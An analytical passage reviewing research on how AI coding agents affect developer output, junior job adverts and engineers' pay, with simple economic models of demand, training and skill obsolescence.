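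Results from Microsoft also suggest that agents can speed up developers who already have AI in their editors. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied the company's rollout of Claude Code and a similar Copilot tool in early 2026. Engineers there had been able to use Copilot in their editors for years, but those who adopted either new tool merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have.

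Quality didn't visibly fall at the company that aimed to double its pull requests. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But teams usually undo a change because it breaks something soon after release. Code that works but is hard to understand may cause trouble only years later, when someone has to change it.

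### Who starts using AI, and when

Developers often take up a new tool when they have a lot to do. Someone who installs Claude Code at the start of a big project would probably have made more commits that month anyway. At Microsoft, Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that engineers who had been opening at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot's command-line agent than those who had opened none. Colleagues' use of the agent mattered even more, with the odds of trying it about three times as high if over a quarter of an engineer's wider team had recently used it as if none had.

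Demirer and colleagues allowed for busy periods by choosing comparison developers who had opened a pull request on the matching day a year earlier. They also ran the same analysis on Docker, a non-AI tool that packages programs to run the same way on different computers. Developers who adopted Docker made 23% more commits in the long run. Docker itself may help developers work faster, so the researchers treat 23% as the most that busy periods could have added to AI's apparent effect. That is well below the 109% increase for agents working alongside developers.

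The Docker result also helps with another weakness of the study. The study compares developers in 2025 with others in 2024, so its estimate of AI's effect includes the effects of anything else that changed between those years. The Docker comparison has the same flaw, so the 23% should include those effects too.

At the company with the doubling target, early adopters of AI were already far more productive than their colleagues before they used it. The researchers therefore compared each developer's output with their own earlier output, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone. They estimate that AI use raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 for all developers at once, and the researchers can't tell whether AI caused it.

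Even the 1.5 figure is uncertain, because developers with more work to do may use AI more. The heaviest users opened about three times as many pull requests as before, while light users showed no gain. Two stricter methods reduced the estimated effect of starting to use AI from 42% to between 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant by the usual standard. These methods may understate a gain that grows with practice.

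Chen and Stratton avoided some of this problem by comparing whole firms, since one engineer's busy month hardly affects when a company's lawyers approve a new tool. But a firm that is about to expand may speed up approval, and its output might have grown without AI.

### Experienced developers and unfamiliar code

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti et al., *Science*, 2026) estimated how much of each developer's code AI had written, instead of relying on the date they adopted a tool. The researchers started with Python functions (short, self-contained blocks of code) that people had written in 2018, before capable AI tools existed. One language model described each function in English, and another wrote a new function from the description. The researchers then trained a program to tell the human and AI versions apart.

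By the end of 2024, AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States, compared with 23% to 24% in France and Germany and 20% in India. These estimates are based on code that about 160,000 developers in six countries had published on GitHub. Coding agents were not yet common, so the shares are probably much higher now.

When a US developer's AI use rose from zero to 29% of functions, their commits rose by an estimated 3.6%. Daniotti et al. calculated from earlier experiments that the same amount of use should raise productivity by 6% to 16%. Errors in detecting AI code probably explain part of the gap. If the detection program mislabels some human code as AI code, a developer's AI use may seem to jump in a quarter when it didn't change, which makes the estimated effect smaller.

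Experienced developers accounted for the whole gain, with a 6.2% rise in commits. The researchers found no significant effect for early-career developers, even though people new to GitHub used AI for 37% of their functions, compared with 27% for the most experienced. Experienced developers may be quicker to notice mistakes in AI's code.

Other studies disagree about whether junior developers gain more. Copilot helped them more in Microsoft's trial, but He and colleagues found similar gains for junior and senior engineers. Demirer and colleagues found large gains among the developers least active on GitHub, but those developers aren't necessarily junior. A senior engineer at a bank, for example, may rarely work on public code.

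Experience with AI may also matter. At He and colleagues' company, developers' output kept rising as they used AI more. Demirer and colleagues instead credit better models, because the gains of Claude Code's earliest users rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users after that release, but so few developers at their company still worked without AI that the test could easily have missed a gain.

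AI also seems to help developers move into new areas. Daniotti et al. found that developers who used AI for 29% of their functions tried 2.7% more new combinations of libraries, again mainly because of experienced developers. Each library tends to serve a particular purpose, such as drawing charts or reading a database, so a new combination often means a new kind of work. The result hardly changed when the researchers counted only the 5,000 most common libraries, so the increase didn't come just from obscure ones. Developers may not understand the libraries they try, however. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who had AI's help with an unfamiliar library learned less about it than people who worked without it.

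## Surveys and job adverts on the skills engineers need

Researchers have surveyed developers about which tasks they hand to AI and which they do themselves, because records of commits and releases reveal little about this. They have also studied job adverts to find out which skills employers now want.

### What developers hand over

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) is the largest recent survey, with 30,903 responses from 169 countries, although fewer than half of the respondents answered the main questions about AI. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of developers who work with AI use it to write code in areas they already know, and 61% use it for debugging. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live production systems.

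*What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), by the software training and consulting firm Ardan Labs, lists more of the answers. Developers use AI to answer straightforward technical questions (59%), write or improve tests (58%) and understand a codebase that is new to them (50%). Ardan Labs' figures for coding and debugging are two or three percentage points higher than Stack Overflow's, perhaps because the firm counted a different group of respondents.

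Of these figures, the 20% comes closest to measuring AI's role in cloud work, but it is hard to interpret. Many developers never deploy anything, because a platform team does it for them. If 30% of respondents worked on live systems and two-thirds of those used AI for it, the figure would be 20%, and AI would be as common in operations as in coding. Also, a developer who asks an agent for the Terraform code behind the shop's invoice storage might count that as writing code.

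Developers have reasons to be more careful with live systems. In the survey, 48% trusted AI's output when they could easily verify it, but only 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. Automated tests can check a new function in seconds, but an overly broad permission is harder to catch because it causes no error.

According to Ardan Labs, 46% of developers don't use AI for communication tasks and don't plan to. When developers need a specific answer, 72% ask the people they work with and 63% look in the code. Some of what they need to know may not be written down, and lacking such unwritten knowledge was also one of the AI's handicaps in METR's first experiment.

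Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37% of respondents to a shorter survey in April 2026 used agents at work every day, up from 14% in the 2025 survey. Daily use was more common among architects (52%), who design systems, than among developers (40%). Agents may therefore help with design as well as coding, though the figures don't show what the architects used them for.

None of these surveys used a random sample. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow promotes its survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Developers who now ask AI instead of visiting the site are less likely to see the survey, so it could understate AI use. A survey about AI may instead overstate it. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* describes one with 7,258 respondents, whose organisers warned that it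 had probably attracted developers who already used AI and cared about it.

### Smaller surveys and Anthropic's engineers

For *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 practitioners in 38 countries between May and November 2025. They asked about every stage of a software product's life, and writing code was again the most common use of AI, followed by testing and checking, personal assistance and maintenance. Most organisations gave staff access to AI tools, but fewer paid for training. Respondents expected AI to redefine their jobs more than replace them.

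*Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* reports a May 2025 survey of 57 employees at one technology company, in departments from finance to research. Everyone put correct code first. After that, salespeople valued security most, while researchers wanted tools they could adapt to specialised code.

The same paper reviews 35 earlier surveys, most of them about ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot. The tasks in those surveys range from generating tests to writing commit messages, but none is specifically about configuring cloud services or deploying software. Few of the surveys covered agents either. Evidence on cloud work is therefore scarce partly because of what researchers chose to ask.

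Engineers at Anthropic spoke more directly about working outside their specialty, saying that AI helped them succeed at technical tasks beyond their usual expertise. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* reports that the company surveyed 132 engineers in August 2025, held 53 interviews and studied records of how staff used Claude Code. The engineers also said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks, mainly tedious ones.

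Interview Query's *Inside Anthropic* adds that debugging was the most common use, at 55%, and that engineers worried about losing skills they had built their careers on. Losing those skills could eventually limit how much engineers delegate to agents, because they can't safely delegate work they can't check.

These opinions come from employees of a company that sells coding tools. The survey is also over a year old, so the share of tasks that engineers can fully delegate may have grown.

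### Three ways an advert can change

Employers can change a job advert in several ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose the online shop advertised for a junior developer in 2022 and again in 2026.

| Change | In the shop's advert | Possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| A new skill | "Experience with coding agents" appears | The job has changed, or the term is fashionable |
| A dropped skill | "Knowledge of AWS permissions" disappears | The skill matters less, or the shop takes it for granted |
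| A higher experience threshold | "Two years' experience" becomes "four years" | The work is harder, or experienced applicants are easier to find |

Job adverts list what employers hope for. An employer might ask for four years' experience and hire someone with two, or hire nobody. Employers can also easily add a fashionable term, so the wording of adverts can change well before the work does.

### Fewer adverts for juniors

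*Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) uses data on about 5.7 million US adverts for software developers between January 2019 and March 2025. The data come from Lightcast, a company that collects online job adverts from more than 50,000 sources. The main analysis covers the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The researchers classed an advert as junior if it asked for up to three years' experience and senior if it asked for four or more.

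They grouped the adverts by month, metropolitan area, job title and experience level, and then estimated this equation:

$$\ln V = \alpha + \delta J + \theta\,(P \times J) + \mu_{\text{month}} + \gamma_{\text{area}} + \text{controls} + \varepsilon$$

*V* is the number of adverts in a group. *J* is 1 for junior adverts and 0 for senior ones, and *P* is 1 from November 2022 onwards. The terms *μ* and *γ* allow for differences between months and between areas. The controls cover firm size and industry mix, and *ε* is the unexplained remainder. The main result is *θ*, a difference-in-differences estimate of how junior adverts changed relative to senior ones.

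With all the controls, *θ* was −0.154. Since *e*<sup>−0.154</sup> is about 0.86, junior adverts fell by 14% relative to senior adverts. For example, if senior adverts had halved, junior adverts would have fallen by 57%.

Senior adverts fell by more than half. The study's sample contains 45,473 adverts from October 2022 and 18,923 from October 2023. The researchers left out groups with fewer than five adverts, which exaggerates the drop. Even so, most of the decline in junior adverts was part of a slump that affected developers at every level.

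Over the same year, the share of adverts asking for up to three years' experience fell from 20.2% to 14.5%, while the share asking for four or more years rose only from 49.6% to 50.9%. The share stating no experience requirement rose more, from 30.2% to 34.6%, so some employers may have stopped stating one.

To check this, Westby and colleagues trained a program to predict the level of adverts with no stated requirement. It was right 74% of the time on adverts whose level they knew, and including its predictions gave a similar result. However, the program's inputs included each advert's month and year, so it could have learned that later adverts were more often senior and applied that pattern to the rest. That would make the check less independent than it looks.

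### Was ChatGPT the cause?

Westby and colleagues compared software developers with other computing and mathematical occupations. Junior adverts fell relative to senior ones in those occupations too, but the relative fall was 11% to 13% larger in software. The estimates in this comparison add up to a relative fall of about 25% for junior software adverts, well above the main estimate of 14%, so the exact size is uncertain. Mechanical engineering, where language models can do less of the work, showed no clear change.

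Junior adverts also fell more at big employers, by about 20% relative to senior ones at the fifth of firms with the most adverts and by 13% at the rest. The researchers suggest that big firms may have been quicker to reorganise around AI, but some of them had also hired heavily during the pandemic.

The timing raises doubts about ChatGPT's role. The gap between junior and senior adverts widened almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, when few companies could have tested it, let alone redesigned their teams. The researchers also say that junior adverts began to fall relative to senior ones across industries in mid-2022, several months before the release.

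A weak job market could produce a similar pattern. Westby and colleagues cite earlier research, some of it by Modestino, which found that employers ask for more when workers are plentiful. An employer that can choose among experienced engineers laid off elsewhere has less reason to consider a beginner. Mechanical engineering is an imperfect check on this explanation because it probably didn't go through a similar boom and slump.

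The share of software adverts requiring a degree stayed at about 55%, which fits the job-market explanation less well, because employers in a weak market tend to ask for more education as well as more experience. AI and the weak market could both have contributed, and a comparison around a single date can't separate their effects well. The main analysis also ends in 2023, before coding agents, so it can't show how agents have affected adverts.

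### More experience for the same job

The average experience requirement rose from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 a year later, an increase of about four months. Employers may have wanted more experience for the same jobs, or they may have advertised more senior jobs.

Suppose 80% of adverts are for software engineers with four years' experience and 20% are for principal engineers, a more senior job, with nine years. The average requirement is five years. It would rise to 5.4 years if employers started asking software engineers for four and a half years, but also if the requirements for both jobs stayed the same and the principal engineers' share of adverts grew to 28%.

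To tell these explanations apart, Westby and colleagues calculated the average requirement from each title's share of adverts, *s<sub>i</sub>*, and its average required experience, *e<sub>i</sub>*:

$$E = \sum_i s_i e_i$$

Updating only the experience requirements raised the average experience required by about 0.35 years, while updating only the mix of job titles raised it by about 0.01. Almost all of the increase therefore came from higher requirements within the same titles.

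The researchers also looked at employers who had advertised the same job title in the same area both before and after ChatGPT's release. Between October 2022 and October 2023, the share of these employers' adverts that asked for up to three years' experience fell from 21.7% to 14.7%, much as in the full sample. In the full sample, the average requirement for a "software engineer" could rise without any employer changing its requirements, for example if start-ups that accepted beginners stopped advertising while banks carried on. The similar fall among continuing employers is fairly good evidence that they raised their requirements for the same job, although a firm can keep the title "software engineer" and still make the work harder.

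An average increase of four months in required experience is a small change for most engineers. It matters more to people looking for a first job, because an employer that raises its requirement from two years to four excludes them for two more years.

### Skills added and skills dropped

Requests for AI skills grew slowly. Westby and colleagues found that 13.1% of software adverts named at least one AI or machine-learning skill in October 2024, up from 10.5% two years earlier. Junior adverts with such a skill fell from 1,915 to 1,029, or 46%, while senior ones fell by 9%. (The paper gives these falls as 86% and 10% because it divides by the later number.)

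The researchers conclude that AI skills did not broadly protect juniors. To test this properly, they would need to compare the 46% with the fall in all junior adverts over the same two years.

Their list of 110 AI skills also has no entry for large language models, writing prompts or any coding assistant. It does include PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, and older methods such as random forests. An employer that wanted developers who could supervise an agent wouldn't have counted as seeking AI skills. The figures measure demand for people who build AI systems, and much of that demand existed before ChatGPT.

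For each of the other 100 most common skills, the researchers calculated what share of the adverts naming it were for junior roles. They compared the share in November 2023 with the share predicted by extending the trend from October 2021 to October 2022. The table shows some of the skills with the largest differences in either direction.

| Skill | Junior share of adverts | Predicted share | Difference, percentage points |
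|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal communication | 20.9% | 0% | +20.9 |
| Problem solving | 16.7% | 13.1% | +3.6 |
| Programming languages | 19.0% | 16.8% | +2.2 |
| .NET, a Microsoft toolkit for building software | 11.1% | 25.3% | −14.1 |
| Machine learning | 16.8% | 33.5% | −16.7 |
| Operations | 14.1% | 31.0% | −16.9 |

Westby and colleagues interpret this as a shift in junior jobs towards communication, problem solving and attention to detail, and away from AI skills. The evidence for that is weak, because the differences depend heavily on the predictions. The earlier trend for communication was falling so steeply that the method predicted no junior adverts, which was never likely. Machine learning is near the bottom only because the method predicted that its junior share would reach a third. Its actual share was slightly higher than that of problem solving.

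The shares also don't show whether employers added or dropped a skill. The junior share for .NET would fall if employers stopped asking juniors for it, asked more seniors for it, or advertised fewer junior jobs of every kind. A better measure would be the percentage of junior adverts that name .NET, before and after.

The published ranking is of little help on cloud work because none of the five skills at either end is a cloud service. "Operations" could mean running servers, but it might also cover the everyday running of a business. Code review and system design are also missing from both ends. The researchers argue that experienced developers are becoming more valuable because they can check AI's work and design larger systems. This is plausible, but their data on skills don't test it.

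Developers are adding skills more than replacing them. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 79% wanted to improve their AI skills, while 52% were still learning new coding skills. Stack Overflow attributes the interest in AI partly to pressure to keep up, so the 79% doesn't necessarily mean that most jobs require AI skills.

### Generalists and specialists

Many people in the industry expect AI to turn engineers into generalists who can work on any part of a system. For example, a developer who looks after an online shop's server might need a download button on the order page. In the past, they might have waited for a colleague who specialises in web pages, but now they can have an AI agent write the button in a few minutes.

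Anthropic's engineers describe this kind of change, and Daniotti et al. found that developers elsewhere have used AI to try new combinations of libraries. Half of the developers in Stack Overflow's survey use AI to understand an unfamiliar codebase. But two-thirds use it for code in areas they already know, so much of its use doesn't broaden their work.

People who run a software business alone have to be generalists. In Stack Overflow's survey, the share of respondents who reported working in an organisation of one rose from 3.9% in 2025 to 10.5% in 2026, and Stack Overflow suggests that agents made working alone easier. However, it also reports that the share who were freelancers, contractors or self-employed stayed about the same. The increase may come partly from how people answered the question, or from who took the survey.

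The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, surveyed its readers in early 2026 and received more than 900 responses. *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026) reports that 95% of respondents used AI at least weekly. Orosz and Nilsson (2026), in *The impact of AI on software engineers in 2026*, conclude from the responses that AI strengthens tendencies engineers already had rather than pushing them all into one new role. If they are right, an engineer who always liked to work on everything will take on a wider range of work, while one who prefers databases may specialize in them further.

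A team of generalists may still need specialists. For example, a web specialist may have to review a new button and notice that blind customers can't use it with a screen reader. If other developers make many more such changes, the specialist could have more work than before. But if agents rarely make such mistakes, one specialist could support several teams, and the company would need fewer specialists.

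To help test the generalist claim, researchers could count the areas each job advert covers, such as web pages, databases and cloud services, and see whether the number rises for the same job title. Westby and colleagues instead measured experience and individual skills, and a higher experience threshold doesn't mean that a job has become broader.

Tests of language models give some support to the claim that knowledge of particular tools is losing value, because the models can supply many vendor-specific details. In the adverts, .NET did worse than its earlier trend while the broad category of programming languages did slightly better, as one would expect if employers cared less about individual products. But .NET is only one product, and its trend was predicted from 13 months of data. JetBrains' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that developers would like to hand mundane tasks to AI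 and keep control of creative and complex ones. Engineers need knowledge of a tool for mundane tasks, such as looking up the name of a setting, but also to find out why a live system has failed, which often isn't mundane.

Higher experience requirements in job adverts also don't show whether employers want better judgement or more knowledge of particular tools. Employers may want better judgement because AI can supply the details, but more experienced engineers have usually also learned more about particular tools.

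## Economic theory of how cheaper code affects engineers' pay

If AI lets each engineer produce more, a given piece of software takes fewer engineers to make. But the software also costs less, so customers may order more of it. Economists can work out which effect is larger with a short calculation, although engineers' pay also depends on how many people can do the job.

### A simple model of pay

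Suppose that all engineers are alike, their pay is the only cost of making software, and competition stops firms from charging more than that cost. The change in pay then depends on three numbers.

Productivity, *a*, is the amount of finished software an engineer produces relative to before AI, so a 20% gain makes *a* equal to 1.2. Counting lines of code would exaggerate the gain, because bottlenecks such as review hold back releases. The elasticity of demand, *e*, measures how strongly customers respond to the price. If *e* is 2, they buy about 2% more software when the price falls by 1%. The elasticity of labour supply, *s*, measures how strongly the number of engineers responds to pay. If *s* is 1, a 1% raise attracts about 1% more engineers.

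Let pay, *w*, the price of software and the number of engineers all equal 1 before AI. Software now costs *w*/*a* to make, so customers buy (*w*/*a*)<sup>−*e*</sup> of it. There are *w*<sup>*s*</sup> engineers, who together produce *a* times that amount. Setting production equal to purchases gives the new level of pay:

$$a\,w^{s} = \left(\frac{w}{a}\right)^{-e} \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = a^{(e-1)/(e+s)}$$

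If engineers became 20% more productive and their pay didn't change, software would become 17% cheaper. With *e* at 0.5, customers would buy only about 10% more, while the existing engineers could produce 20% more. Employers would need about 9% fewer engineers, so pay would start to fall. Some engineers would then leave for other work, and lower pay would make software cheaper still, so customers would buy a little more. With *s* at 1, pay would settle 6% below where it started.

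If *e* were 2, the same 17% price cut would make customers want 44% more software. Employers would need 20% more engineers and would raise pay to compete for them. Higher pay would attract more people to the job and push the price of software partway back up, until pay settled 6% higher than it started.

| Elasticity of demand | Price of software | Software bought | Engineers employed | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
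| 0.5 | −22% | +13% | −6% | −6% |
| 1 | −17% | +20% | No change | No change |
| 2 | −11% | +28% | +6% | +6% |

In this model, engineers receive everything customers spend on software, so their pay rises or falls with total spending. A price cut raises total spending when the elasticity of demand is above 1 and lowers it when the elasticity is below 1.

If pay in other occupations stayed the same, a software wage premium of 33% would fall to about 25% in the first case and rise to about 42% in the last.

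Labour supply determines whether the effect is mostly on pay or on jobs. Training an engineer takes years, so *s* is probably low at first. If *s* were 0 and *e* were 2, pay would rise by about 10% and employment wouldn't change. If *s* were 4 instead, pay would rise by only 3% and employment by 13%. A raise caused by strong demand could therefore shrink as new graduates arrive.

The model doesn't account for firms with little competition, which may keep the savings. If they didn't cut prices at all, customers would buy no more software than before, and with *s* at 1, pay would fall by 17% however elastic demand was. The model also leaves out AI subscriptions and cloud bills, which use up part of the savings. It holds customers' incomes and pay in other occupations constant, and it doesn't distinguish between a beginner and someone with twenty years' experience.

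### How much more software people want

The most important number in the model is the elasticity of demand, and nobody has a good estimate of it for software made with AI. Bessen (2026) argues in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* that demand is elastic. Bessen calculates that output per US developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total software output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year, so employers needed more developers even though each produced more.

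Price cuts may not have caused this growth. Companies also bought more software because customers got smartphones and shops moved online, and might have done so at the old prices. Bessen counts new and better products as part of the response to technology, which is reasonable for predicting jobs but makes his elasticity broader than the simple model's. He calls the figures since 2022 only suggestive.

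Demand can become less elastic over time. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2017), a study of two centuries of US textile, steel and car production, found that automation at first created jobs because demand was highly elastic. In textiles, this job growth lasted for more than a century. By the mid-20th century, people already had plenty of clothes, and cheaper cloth no longer increased demand enough to make up for the labour that machines saved.

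Demand for software may be far from saturated. Many small organisations have never paid for a program of their own, and a choir that couldn't afford $20,000 for a rehearsal planner might pay $500. But the choir needs only one planner, however cheap they become. Fortune (2026) raises the possibility that AI will meet existing demand for office work in general with fewer people. Demirer and colleagues found that total use of new apps was flat, which is slight evidence that demand is limited, though their findings cover consumer apps much better than software that companies build for themselves.

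### Expert tasks and easy tasks

Even if demand is elastic, pay can fall when AI lets many more people do the job. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, explain this using accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both lost routine tasks to computers between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks' hourly pay rose 39% after inflation, while their number fell 32%. Inventory clerks' pay fell 13%, while their number rose 175%.

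The difference came from the tasks the software left to workers. Accounting software did the basic bookkeeping and left clerks with problems that took training to solve. Inventory systems did the calculations and record-keeping that had required training, and left workers to count and stock shelves, which almost anyone can do. Across 303 occupations, pay rose by 18% when the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation. Autor and Thompson measured expertise by how specialised the words in task descriptions were, which is an ingenious but indirect method.

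The simple model can include this effect with one more number, *m*, for the size of the pool of qualified people compared with before AI:

$$w = \left(\frac{a^{\,e-1}}{m}\right)^{1/(e+s)}$$

This example keeps the 20% productivity gain, elastic demand (*e* = 2) and *s* = 1. If AI makes the pool 50% larger, pay falls by 7% and employment rises by 39%. If the pool shrinks by 20%, pay rises by 14% and employment falls by 8%. In both cases, pay and employment move in opposite directions, as they did for the clerks. With these numbers, pay falls whenever the pool grows by more than 20%.

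Autor and Thompson's model also assumes elastic demand. They accept that employers might have hired fewer accounting clerks simply because they already had all the bookkeeping they wanted.

Knowledge of tools can be the hard part of one job and a minor part of another. Suppose the online shop employs a junior administrator mainly to write AWS permission rules. Knowing the syntax qualifies the administrator for the job. If an agent writes the rules, a web designer who has never used AWS might be able to do the job, and the administrator's pay will probably fall. Thompson gives taxi drivers as a similar case in an MIT Sloan article. Satellite navigation replaced their knowledge of local streets, which led to lower wages and many more drivers.

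The engineer hired to design the shop's systems may also spend an hour a week looking up permission syntax. When the agent takes over the lookup, the engineer has more time to decide which programs should have access to customers' invoices. Design judgement then makes up more of the job, and pay rises if few people have that judgement.

When AI takes over the lookup, engineers who can design systems become scarcer if teams used to employ some people mostly for the easy tasks and those people can't do the work that remains. The change doesn't make designers scarcer by itself, because an engineer who could already design systems still can.

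*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) predicts that senior software engineers' pay will rise as AI takes over boilerplate and routine debugging. It predicts that entry-level pay will fall because writing working code was the expert part of junior engineers' work. Junior employment could grow, because people who know what they want to build but lack technical skills could enter the field.

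The 14% fall in adverts for junior jobs relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's release doesn't fit the last part of that prediction. But the newcomers might have other job titles or work for themselves.

How much tool knowledge AI can replace depends partly on whether anyone has written it down. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Davis distinguishes textbook knowledge, which AI may be able to replace, from tacit knowledge, which people gain through experience. AWS's documentation is textbook knowledge, while tacit knowledge includes an engineer's memory that removing a strange-looking permission broke the shop's refunds two years ago.

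The boundary can shift, because AI can learn unstated rules from enough examples. Public code contains many examples of permission rules, but only the shop's own records could show why it kept that rule. If the engineer writes the reason in a file that the agent reads, the agent has that knowledge too.

AI could also widen pay gaps among experienced engineers. Garicano (2025) argues in *AI and the Future of Talent* that small advantages in expert judgement become very valuable when AI applies them on a large scale. An engineer who makes slightly better design decisions is worth more if agents carry out fifty of them a week instead of five.

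### Junior work as payment for training

A junior engineer fixing a button may take up senior colleagues' time that is worth more than the fix. An employer can accept that loss if the junior later does enough useful work for less pay than the work is worth. *Training in the Age of AI*, by Garicano and Rayo, treats this as an exchange in which juniors do routine work in return for training. In the model, juniors can't pay for training in cash and can't credibly promise to pay later.

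AI does much of the routine work, so a beginner has less to offer in exchange for training. But it also makes a fully trained person more productive, which makes training more valuable. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes these effects as a rising floor and a rising ceiling.

Training is at least as profitable as it was before AI if a fully trained person produces more than about 2.72 times (Euler's number) as much as a beginner who is only just better than AI. Suppose a trained engineer produces $300,000 of software a year and such a beginner produces $100,000. The ratio is 3, so training remains at least as profitable as before. If better agents raise the two amounts to $360,000 and $150,000, the ratio falls to 2.4, and training may no longer be as profitable as it was before AI.

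This number can be derived from a simplified version of the bargain, in which the senior keeps everything the junior produces during training and the junior can leave at any time. To make staying worthwhile, the senior has to teach quickly enough for the junior's output to grow at the rate of interest. Longer training gives the senior more years of free work, but the junior has to start at a lower level. The most profitable length is one divided by the interest rate, or ten years at 10%, during which the junior's output grows by a factor of 2.72.

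A junior therefore starts at about 37% of a trained person's output. AI doesn't interfere with training unless its level is higher than that. If it is, the lowest-level work has no value, so training has to start at a higher level and end sooner. The senior then has less knowledge to sell, and further advances in AI could make training unprofitable.

Software fits this model only loosely. Junior engineers earn decent salaries, and many learned to code at university or at home before anyone hired them. They can also leave for a competitor after a year, which already gave employers a reason to undertrain them.

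Any firm that gave beginners simple work while they learned saves money now if it stops, and it can try to hire experienced engineers from competitors later. If every firm does this, there will be fewer experienced engineers in ten years, and their pay should rise. Juniors either accept lower pay to get training or don't get hired.

Rayo suggests that former trainees could work for lower pay for longer, that governments could offer grants or loans, or that universities could teach more of the general principles people need to judge AI's output. Autor and Thompson are not very worried about the problem. They point to medical residencies and trade apprenticeships as ways to gain experience outside ordinary jobs, and expect similar arrangements to appear if trained people are valuable enough. However, medicine's licensing rules give trainees a reason to complete a residency, and software has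 no comparable rules.

### Skills that go out of date

Engineers' old skills were losing value long before language models could code. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, compared US job adverts from 2007 and 2019. In computer and mathematical jobs, 47% of the 2019 adverts asked for at least one skill that had been absent or very rare in 2007. About 16% of the 2007 adverts listed a skill that had nearly or completely disappeared by 2019, such as Adobe Flash, once a popular tool for web animation.

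Employers asked for new skills in about 41% of adverts for technical jobs, whether the job was for a beginner or for someone with twelve years' experience. In other occupations, they asked for new skills less often in adverts for experienced workers than in adverts for beginners.

Deming and Noray describe earnings as a race between learning and obsolescence. With the symbols changed to avoid confusion, earnings in year *t* of a career are:

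$$\text{earnings}_t = p\,\left[H + (t-1)g\right](1-d)^{t-1}$$

Here *H* is what the worker knew on leaving education, *g* is what they learn each year, *d* is the share of job tasks that are new each year, and *p* is the pay for each unit of skill. Suppose an engineer starts on $100,000 and learns enough each year to add $10,000 to their salary. After ten years, they would earn $200,000 if none of their skills went out of date, about $163,000 if *d* were 2%, and about $120,000 if *d* were 5%.

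Actual earnings follow a similar but milder pattern. Graduates in computer science and engineering earned about 45% more than graduates in most other subjects early in their careers, and 33% more by age 50. Their pay still grew, but other graduates partly caught up. The effect came more from the jobs than from the degrees. People with other degrees who worked in technical jobs started with a premium of nearly 40%, which fell to 20% within a decade.

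Obsolescence also gives fast learners a reason to leave technical careers, because what they learn doesn't accumulate. Technical graduates with higher test scores left these careers more often and at younger ages.

AI could make engineers' skills obsolete sooner by changing tools faster. An engineer who spent 2025 learning how to phrase requests for one coding agent may not need that skill for the next version. But AI could also slow obsolescence. If engineers can rely on agents for the names of settings, they can spend their time on skills that stay useful longer, such as limiting the damage when a service fails. Experience would then become more valuable, provided that engineers still get enough practice to learn those skills.

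A skill can also lose its value without hurting the people who had it. Deming and Noray cite a study by Horton and Tambe, which found that demand for Flash skills quickly collapsed after Apple announced it would not support Flash. Programmers' wages didn't suffer, because they learned other skills. Learning new skills protected their wages because employers still needed programmers. It might not if AI reduced the value of knowing the details of many tools at once.

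### Deciding, delivering and who does them

All these mechanisms depend on which tasks AI leaves to people. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering a result that someone is accountable for. AI has compressed the second part, but they argue that better models alone won't overcome the obstacles in the first and third.

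A review of earlier studies found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. If AI reduced that time to nothing and the rest of the work stayed the same, output per engineer would rise by 10% at the low end and 156% at the high end. The range is too wide to support a precise estimate, but except at the top of it, instant code would fall well short of doubling an engineer's output.

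Deciding what to build is slow because somebody has to understand customers, the business and sometimes the law. The firm then has to check the software and take responsibility for faults, which slows delivery. Narayanan and Kapoor expect law and professional norms to keep people accountable even after AI becomes more reliable. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the lifting.

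Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will open software engineering to everyone in the way that taxi driving opened up. Supporters of languages such as COBOL and SQL hoped that non-programmers would write their own software, but fewer did than they expected. Narayanan and Kapoor say the barrier was judgement, not syntax. If they are right, *m* in the model will grow slowly. They also think demand for software is highly elastic, so the number of engineers may rise.

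The strongest counterargument is that agents are also taking on the work of deciding and delivering. Code review is part of delivery, and at the company that set out to double its pull requests, AI was reviewing most of them within a year, while people reviewed a smaller share than before.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will make more decisions over time, but they argue that a decision anyone can hand to AI no longer gives a company an advantage, so people move on to harder ones. Human decisions may therefore stay valuable even if fewer people are needed to make them. A shop might need ten engineers to decide how its systems work, but only two to decide what it should sell next. Similarly, if a law required a named person to answer for each release, one person could answer for a hundred releases.

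Engineers may not be the ones who decide what to build. Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy* describes an argument by Garicano, Li and Wu that jobs combine very different tasks because splitting them between people takes coordination. If AI makes coordination easy, a product manager could decide what to build and give the work directly to an AI agent.

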